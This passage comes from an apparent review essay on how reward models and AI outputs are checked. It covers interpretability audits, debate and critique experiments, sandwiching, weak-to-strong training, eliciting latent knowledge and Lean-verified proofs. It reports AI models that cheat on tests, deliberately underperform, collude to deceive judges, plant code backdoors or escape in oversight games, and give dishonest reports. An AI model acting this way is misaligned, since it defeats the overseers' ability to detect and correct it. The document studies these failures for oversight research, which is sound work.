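The agent also missed faults when it had relevant evidence. When it examined a model that cheated on programming tests, the feature dictionary pointed to the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Access to a model's internals may matter more for detecting other behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier audit in which the auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from behaviour alone.

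All these audits examined policies with planted behaviours, not reward models with accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planting behaviours through narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to find.

### Whether inspectors make different mistakes

Inspection also needs evaluators to label examples for probes, name features and decide what a score should depend on. It can still be useful alongside behavioural tests, even if it is less accurate than they are, as long as it misses different faults.

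Let m₁ be the share of faulty reward models that evaluators miss when they judge outputs, m₂ the share that a second test misses, and ρ the correlation between the two kinds of miss. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The table assumes that the first test misses 40%.

| Second test | Missed by second test | Correlation (ρ) | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar evaluators judge the outputs again | 40% | 0.8 | 35% |
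| Inspection, with partly shared errors | 50% | 0.5 | 32% |
| Inspection, with independent errors | 50% | 0 | 20% |

In this example, inspection is the less accurate test but is more useful as a second one. However, a developer who rejects a reward model whenever either test finds a fault will reject more good models. The harmless faults in the grid and Seaquest experiments suggest that inspection could raise many false alarms.

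There are two reasons to expect the errors to differ. First, an evaluator may prefer the longer of two summaries without noticing that they chose it for its length. If an inspector then shows that adding filler raises the score, the same evaluator will probably call that a fault. Second, some faults, such as the low scores for minority groups or the differences that reward models inherited from Llama and Gemma, don't come from mistakes in judging outputs.

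But an evaluator who believes in a bad rule will make the same mistake in both tests. Someone who trusts answers because they contain statistics may also approve of a feature called "cites statistics", even if nothing in the reward model checks whether the statistics are real. A probe trained on that person's labels could have the same flaw.

There is little direct evidence about how independent the errors are. Measuring ρ would require reward models with known faults, and separate verdicts on each from people who judged its outputs and people who inspected its internals. *AuditBench* comes close, but it tested policies rather than reward models, and the same AI agent interpreted both kinds of evidence. The agent could also chat with the model in every run, so the benchmark measures what internal tools add to chat, not how often each method fails alone. Its cases show that internals can sometimes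 reveal behaviour that ordinary chat usually misses, and that both methods can miss the same behaviour. The errors therefore don't overlap completely, but these results can't show whether ρ is closer to 0 or to 0.8.

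## Helping the evaluator, and testing the help with withheld answers

Developers can also keep judging outputs and help evaluators do it better, usually with AI. Someone with an hour to judge a summary of a 300-page report could ask a second model to list the likely errors, then check only the pages relevant to them. Researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning supervision that stays reliable when the system is better at the task than its supervisor. If it works, the help improves both the judgments used to train a reward and the test of the resulting policy.

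### When checking is easier than producing

The idea relies on Leike and colleagues' assumption that checking work is often easier than producing it. Finding the one chapter that a summary misreports may require reading the whole report. But once a critic points out that page 212 contradicts the summary, anyone can check by reading that page.

The assumption is weaker for approval than for rejection, because a single page can prove that a summary contains a mistake but cannot prove that it contains none. A critic's failure to find a mistake is reassuring only if the critic would probably have noticed one.

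Checking a solution can also be harder than producing one. In the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could solve the problem themselves.

### Critiques, debate and decomposition

In the simplest method, a model writes a critique of an output, and the evaluator reads both before giving a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise. Critiques therefore help the evaluator reach the right verdict only if the critic finds real flaws that the evaluator would miss, and the evaluator can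 tell them from invented ones.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which trains the helpers too. People train an assistant using their feedback, then use its help to give feedback on a more capable model. An error that people reward in the assistant can therefore affect the next model.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads the arguments and picks a winner. Training rewards each model for winning. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one, because the opponent will point out its weakest part. Debate fails if a false argument is so complicated that nobody can show the judge where it goes wrong. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

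Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where one model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and judges then do worse than with debate. Open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it prefers, is a harder baseline to beat, because a judge who always agrees with a model that is usually right will also usually be right.

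Decomposition splits a task into parts for the evaluator to check. Wu and colleagues, for example, had people judge summaries of short passages instead of whole books. The method works only if the evaluator can check each part and correct parts add up to a correct whole. The second condition can fail, because a summary can describe every chapter accurately and still give most of its space to the least important one.

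*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines decomposition with debate. Two disagreeing models work together to reduce their dispute to a simpler claim that the judge can verify. The paper argues that this suits weak judges better than having the models compete to persuade the judge, which requires a capable one.

### People with a chatbot

The sandwiching design can test all these methods, because researchers can use experts or an answer key to check how often the helped evaluators were right. In the full version, non-experts adjust a model until they are satisfied with it, and experts examine the result only afterwards. The researchers then improve the method and repeat the process, aiming for a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, without any experts.

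Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in 2022. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. Four people answered 100 exam questions with the model's help and 100 without it. Another four did the same for the timed story questions. Every question had four choices, so guessing would get 25% right.

| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
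|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people using the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the exams, participants found it useful to ask about each answer choice separately and reset the conversation between questions, because inconsistent replies showed when the model was uncertain. For the stories, they asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them.

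Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback removes a major difficulty of real oversight, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. Even with the feedback, participants were overconfident. At 99% confidence, their combined vote was right 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories.

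### How much of the gain came from catching mistakes

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. The difference was larger in a replication with a stronger model (3.6 against 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If participants had succeeded mainly by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have helped.

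By a rough calculation, this strategy could score about 76%, close to the participants' 75.4%. If people guess whenever they don't know an answer, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. If they answer those questions themselves and copy a model that is right 57.2% of the time on the others, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76.

The close match could be a coincidence, because the model may have done worse on questions that people also found hard. Hard questions might also have caused both the long conversations and the mistakes. But the calculation shows that a team can beat both of its members by a wide margin without catching any of the model's errors. The gain may not last, because if the model gets everything right that the person knows, this strategy gives the team exactly the model's score.

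The story questions are better evidence for oversight. Participants had no time to read the stories, so they could rarely know the answer in advance. The reanalysis also found no relationship between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants could check the model's quotations, though, because they had the text.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language) that participants were unlikely to know. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, which had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. With its help, people were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Another group first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model had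 got wrong, where an evaluator needs to disagree with it, but this finding was exploratory.

The main experiment gave people more time and let them use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The half with the list scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead non-experts in a useful direction.

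In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. An incorrect answer can contain many true statements, and confirming some of them may have made people trust the conclusion. Ten people who did the same research without seeing the model's answer scored 73% on average, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answer did harm.

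In the extended version, Recchia and colleagues also tried automated decomposition. One model split an answer into factual claims, a program checked each claim by searching the web, and the model combined the results into a verdict. This was no more accurate than asking the model directly. They caution that these null results apply to simple methods and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

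### Debate and critique experiments

Debate has worked best when the judge cannot see the evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that in experiments with hidden passages, debaters helped judges by quoting the relevant parts, and that the advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Some of the benefit therefore comes from showing judges relevant evidence rather than from helping them judge it better.

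*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People judged the claims 4–10% more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Judges with mainstream beliefs benefited most, gaining up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims, while sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims gained 4.7%.

Carro and colleagues published a less impressive result in October 2026. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028), but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two statements. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value was 1.0, so the increase could easily be chance. Weaker AI models did not improve as judges.

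Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a weak AI judge. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem and the solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict automatically.

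They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. A judge that approves everything would be 70% accurate if 70% of the solutions were correct, but its macro-F1 would be only 41%.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
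| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In the other three pairings, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones.

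Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic, taking the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

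Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they call this condition a well-supported hypothesis. They recommend checking before deployment whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. But comparing the critic with the judge requires correct answers, so a developer can't do it on outputs that nobody can grade.

### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

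Engels and colleagues tried to predict how often oversight would succeed as systems get stronger. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. From the results of many matches, they gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

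They then fitted curves relating skill in each game to general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. A 400-point gap in general ability means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The table gives the modelled success rates at that gap.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
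| Backdoor code | Find a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The estimates are for nested oversight, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of stages that gives the best overall chance, and found that the chance of success falls further when the final system is even stronger.

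Debate looked promising because better judges chose the right answer more often, while better debaters were no harder to judge. But the questions did not get harder, so Recchia and colleagues suggest that better judges may have known more of the answers already. To separate this effect from any benefit of debate, an experiment would have to make the questions harder as the judges improved.

The games also simplify oversight in other ways. In the programming game, for example, stronger models had more success mainly because more of their planted flaws worked, not because they hid them better. People would find many of these flaws obvious.

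### How many gold labels an AI judge can save

Developers may be able to collect only a few hundred gold labels for a test, but an AI judge can give verdicts on many thousands of outputs. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on how much those verdicts can help.

The judge's raw verdicts can be badly misleading. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by its own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 10 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and the mistakes it shares with each model right, so it scores A at 95 and B at 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90. If several models are better than the judge in this way, the judge reverses their ranking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber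 and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap and found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

The remedy is to estimate the judge's bias using a small set of gold labels. Suppose a judge approves 80% of a model's 100,000 answers. On 1,000 answers with gold labels, it approves 79%, but only 65% are correct. Subtracting this 14-point difference from 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 66%. Unlike the correction that failed for persuasive answers, this one uses gold labels for the model under test. It therefore remains valid even if training has changed the judge's error rate, but it requires new labels for every new model.

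The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can do better than multiply the effective number of gold labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are correct. The multiplier is then at most 2, so using the judge reduces the number of gold labels needed by at most half.

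To see why, take a model that is right 90% of the time. The test has to measure the 10% of answers that are wrong. A judge that is also right 90% of the time makes as many mistakes as the model. Even if it catches every wrong answer, all its mistakes are then rejections of correct answers, so half of its rejections are false alarms. The table gives the number of gold labels needed with a judge to match the precision of 1,000 gold labels without one.

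| Judge of a model that is 90% correct | Agreement with gold labels | ρ² | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error, rejects as many correct answers | 90% | 0.44 | 556 |
| Misses half the errors, rejects as many correct answers | 90% | 0.20 | 802 |
| Catches every error, rejects few correct answers | 99% | 0.90 | 101 |

The theorem applies to outputs scored as right or wrong, though a slightly weaker version allows the judge to give graded scores. It treats the judge as a black box and does not model which questions the judge finds difficult. It does not depend on the judge being an AI, so it applies equally to cheap human labellers who stand in for experts.

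The last row shows the exception, where judging is much easier than answering. A judge can then be right more often than the model, and the savings can be large. So the limit applies where the main assumption of scalable oversight fails. A critique could help by making the judge more accurate than the model it judges. In experiments on MMLU and on chatbot answers, however, Dorner and colleagues saw savings of more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

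### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Another approach leaves the evaluator's mistakes in the training data and hopes that the trained model won't copy them. A capable model may already have a good idea of what makes a summary accurate, so imperfect labels might be enough to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human evaluator. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure:

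1. Train a small model on correct labels, and measure its accuracy.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best it could do.

The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 72%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%. Training on the small model's labels has then recovered 12 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, a PGR of 60%. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than the small one.

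Burns and colleagues studied how far the large model imitates its supervisor's mistakes. They added a training term that rewards the large model for confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their 22 language datasets. This confidence helps when the large model is right and its supervisor is wrong. But Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, warn that a strong model can become confidently wrong in its supervisor's blind spots, where the supervisor can't correct it.

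Later work suggests that the method is less effective when the supervisor is much weaker than the large model, which is when it is most needed. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that on an image-recognition benchmark, the share of the gap recovered was high when the supervisor was nearly as good as the large model could be, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It also advises against training for too long, because the large model then learns its supervisor's errors.

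For reward learning, the corresponding hope is that a reward model trained on evaluators' approval will learn quality instead. This is more plausible if evaluators make random mistakes, which no simple rule predicts, than if they consistently approve persuasive errors.

### When no expert has the answer

Calculating PGR requires correct labels, both to train the best version of the large model and to grade all three models. So PGR, like sandwiching, can't show that a method still works on questions nobody can answer.

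Researchers can more plausibly extend the results to questions experts cannot grade if they know why a method worked. In the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, many people who rejected a wrong answer had caught the model contradicting itself. Looking for contradictions won't help if the model's wrong answers are consistent. Looking up a quotation should work however capable the model is, as long as the evaluator has the source and the quotation settles the question. Researchers can also test whether the benefit shrinks as the questions get harder and the models get stronger, but only while experts can still grade the answers.

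A method also needs more than accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir and colleagues propose the agent score difference, which measures how much better a truthful model scores than a deceptive one. This is closer to what training responds to, since a policy learns from the difference between its rewards. But researchers still need to know which answers are true to calculate it.

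*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a problem that follows from this. After evaluators with AI assistance have approved a system, a person may see it do something that looks wrong. The system may have failed, or it may have understood something the person has not. In a sandwiching experiment, the researchers would look up the answer. When there is no answer to look up, the overseer has to decide whether to trust the method or their own judgment, and the method's record on easier questions doesn't show which of them is wrong this time.

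## Whether any test avoids the evaluator's limits

Evaluators who can't tell which outputs are good may also supply a bad reference reward, bad labels and bad descriptions of a reward model's features. People who defend testing by behaviour use this to answer the case against it. Their reply is an argument with two premises:

1. Every test of a learned reward compares the reward, or the outputs of a policy trained on it, with some standard of what is good.
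2. The standard comes from human judgment.
3. Every test therefore inherits the limits of that judgment.

The reply settles the dispute only if it also shows that tests with the same limits are equally weak. Testing the reward directly would then be no better than watching the policy.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Even an inspector who reverses one claim in a summary and checks whether the score changes needs a standard, which here is that the score should depend on whether the insurer's losses rose or fell. Premise 2 and the extra step are easier to question.

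### Why choices alone don't reveal what people want

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's choices alone, however many are recorded, aren't enough to work out both what the person wants and how they go wrong. A developer therefore can't get around a fallible evaluator by learning the evaluator's mistakes from recorded choices alone and correcting for them.

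A person can be modelled by a reward function R, which captures what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and must infer R from it.

Suppose an evaluator always picks the smoothly written summary over the accurate one. At least two explanations fit.

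| What the evaluator wants (R) | How the evaluator chooses (p) | Summary chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistakes smooth writing for accuracy | The smooth one |
| Smooth writing | Recognises smooth writing correctly | The smooth one |

An evaluator who cannot check summaries for accuracy may choose smooth ones either because they want smooth writing or because they want accuracy and mistake smoothness for it. A reward model should favour smooth summaries in the first case and accurate ones in the second. Recording more of these choices would not show which case applies, because both explanations predict the same choices. The developer could ask the evaluator, but the answer is also behaviour, and using it means assuming that people describe their own aims correctly.

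Some explanations are more extreme. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p, which does for each reward function what p would do for its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Someone who always puts their cups on the table rather than the floor may prefer the table and pick the best option. The behaviour fits equally well with preferring the floor and always picking the worst option, although nobody believes that explanation.

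This ambiguity is harder to resolve than the one Ng and Russell found in inverse reinforcement learning. If a person always acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can rule out most wrong reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no number of environments is enough when the person's planner is also unknown.

The potential loss is large. Suppose a robot arm gets 1 point for putting a cup on the table and −1 for putting it on the floor, or the other way round, and doesn't know which. If it always uses the table, it loses 2 points per cup when the floor is the right place. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point per cup on average in either case, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller loss. The paper cites a general theorem that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest possible regret.

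When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour contain enough information to reproduce it, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few extra lines of code can turn the behaviour into a very bad explanation. For example, the reward function can give 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else, and the planner can pick the action with the highest reward. This explanation treats every mistake as deliberate, yet it is close to the shortest one available.

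The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to quantify each such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the true explanation is longer, and they state this as a conjecture. They also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

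"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that reward learning needs normative assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply these assumptions. This is good support for premise 2, because somebody has to make them.

But some of these assumptions are modest. When experimenters trust a reader with unlimited time over one with three minutes, they assume that people judge a story better after reading it properly, which anyone can accept without having read the story. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless either, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational and so must already share assumptions of this kind. Their theorem also covers only inferring what people want from their behaviour. Once the owner has said where the cups should go, a sensor can check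 whether they are there.

### A model that reports what the evaluator would believe

When evaluators can't see what happened, they might ask a system that can. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why its answers may be no better than the evaluators' own beliefs. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planning program that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, and the model might represent the tampering internally even though the footage looks fine.

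The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, a second model that reads the predicting model's internal state and answers questions in plain language. Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond, and the question is whether it is still there. People write the training answers for cases they can understand. At least two kinds of reporter would match those answers perfectly. An honest reporter translates what the predicting model represents, while another, usually called the human simulator, works out what a person watching the footage would conclude.

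| What happened | Honest reporter | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief took it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | Gone | Present | Present |

If developers train only on cases like the first two, the labels can't distinguish the honest reporter from the human simulator. If they add cases like the third, some labels will be wrong because the person has also been fooled. The honest reporter then loses points for correct answers, so training favours the human simulator.

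The simulator's answers depend only on the footage, while honest answers also depend on the rest of the predicting model's state. Developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers respond to changes in that state, but a dishonest reporter could also earn this reward. *ELK prize results*, from Alignment Research Center, which also published the original report, describes a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers. If a person would see a 10% chance of theft in some footage, this reporter could answer "gone" for a random tenth of the internal states that fit the footage. Its answers would depend on the state without giving any true information about it. When simulating a person is much simpler than honest translation, this trick is also simpler than honest translation, so a preference for simple reporters would not remove it.

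These arguments show that a dishonest reporter can fit the available labels. How often ordinary training would produce one depends on whether an honest or a dishonest reporter is easier for a network to learn. The reply also applies to inspection, because a probe trained on people's own labels has the same weakness.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Premise 2 could mean either that people decide what they want or that people have to judge whether each output provides it. The first meaning is true of every test but is only a minor problem, since people are the authority on their own goals. The reply depends on the second meaning, which is false for some tasks.

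Formal proof is the clearest exception. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step and reject the proof if one doesn't follow. The person relying on the result doesn't have to understand the argument, but has to check that the code adds no new axioms and never uses the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step.

OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 shows how much this changes. In February, it tried an internal model on ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In September, it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for fluid flow, and published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving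 problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but said they had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Experts therefore accepted an output they could barely read, which should be impossible if every standard depended on judging the output.

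On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that some results without one could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

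The warning proved accurate within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

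Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The number of failures matters because some of them can pass for solutions. Suppose a model solves 300 problems and fails on 3,000, but writes a convincing false proof for 1% of the failures. Then 30 of its 330 apparent solutions, or about 9%, are false. Readers who find the false proofs convincing can't remove them, but a proof checker can, as long as somebody has stated each theorem correctly.

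### What people still have to confirm

A person still has to judge whether that condition is met, because a theorem in Lean may not mean what its author intended. Suppose someone accidentally writes a theorem about all whole numbers greater than 2 and less than 3. There are no such numbers, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them. To catch the mistake, someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

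The written paper needs a separate check, because a Lean proof can be valid when the written argument is false. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof, and asked for a Lean version of that proof. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This verified the theorem but not the argument they had submitted.

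The same mismatch appears in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. At one point the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they conclude that reviewers need to check its intermediate steps as carefully as those of any other proof. They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

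The Lean proof itself still seems sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem was worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, Infobae reports, and only one had a Lean verification. A reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepts would therefore measure correctness almost perfectly but leave out everything else mathematicians want from a proof.

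All of this requires access to the proof. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had settled part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Nobody outside that group can check it, formally or otherwise.

### Programs to run and answers known in advance

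Testing software also avoids the evaluator's limits, though less fully. Someone who can't read a program can still run it and see whether it does the job. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, calls this functional correctness and considers it the most reliable way to evaluate an AI system. It also covers measuring how much energy a scheduling system saves or what a game-playing program scores.

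One of Huyen's examples, from the HumanEval benchmark, asks for a program that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The task description contains two worked examples, and the benchmark runs seven tests. The table shows how three possible programs would do.

| Program | Examples passed | Tests passed | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares every pair of numbers | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 | Yes |
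| Compares only neighbours in the list | 2 of 2 | 5 of 7 | No |
| Compares every pair, but also counts a distance equal to the threshold | 2 of 2 | 7 of 7 | No |

The tests catch the program that checks only neighbours, and nobody has to read its code to find the mistake. But in all seven tests, the right answer is the same whether or not a distance equal to the threshold counts, so the third program passes them all. An eighth test, with the numbers 1 and 2 and a threshold of 1, would reveal its mistake.

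An evaluator who writes executable tests has to anticipate how a program might fail instead of judging the program directly. This is often easier, because one good test works on every program submitted. But evaluators can still overlook failures, and training can exploit what they overlook, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for passing two easy tests per problem. Tests can also be too strict and reject correct programs, for example by requiring a particular error message that the task never mentioned.

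An answer key works in a similar way, since somebody determines the answers before seeing any outputs. Preparing the key is sometimes much easier than answering the questions. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and then ask a system to recover them from the product. An experimenter who changes a figure on page 212 of a report can tell which summaries repeat the altered figure. Liang and colleagues used this advantage when they scored a chatbot's advice against a product table that the customers couldn't see.

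Other keys come from people who answered the questions themselves, and their mistakes matter more as systems improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions. It will still rank a model that is right 80% of the time above one that is right 60%, because the errors can change each score by at most 4 points. But a model that answers every question correctly scores only 96, while one that repeats the key's four mistakes and gets everything else right scores 100. Near the top of the scale, the key therefore measures agreement with the people who wrote it. Unlike a one-time verdict, though, a key can improve over time, because those people can recheck every question on which a strong model disagrees with them.

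Many tasks have no answer key and no program to run. Huyen asks how anyone would define a good essay precisely enough to measure one. Judging part of a task can also be harder than judging the whole, as a single chess move is harder to judge than the result of the game. A summary of an insurer's report is similarly hard to judge because it is one contribution to a decision that depends on many other things.

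### Outcomes that arrive later

Later events sometimes show whether an output was right. If a summary leads an investor to expect higher losses at the insurer, next year's accounts will show whether losses rose, without anyone having to reread the report. Huyen notes that companies already judge some systems this way, measuring fraud detection by the money it saves and recommendation systems by the purchases that follow.

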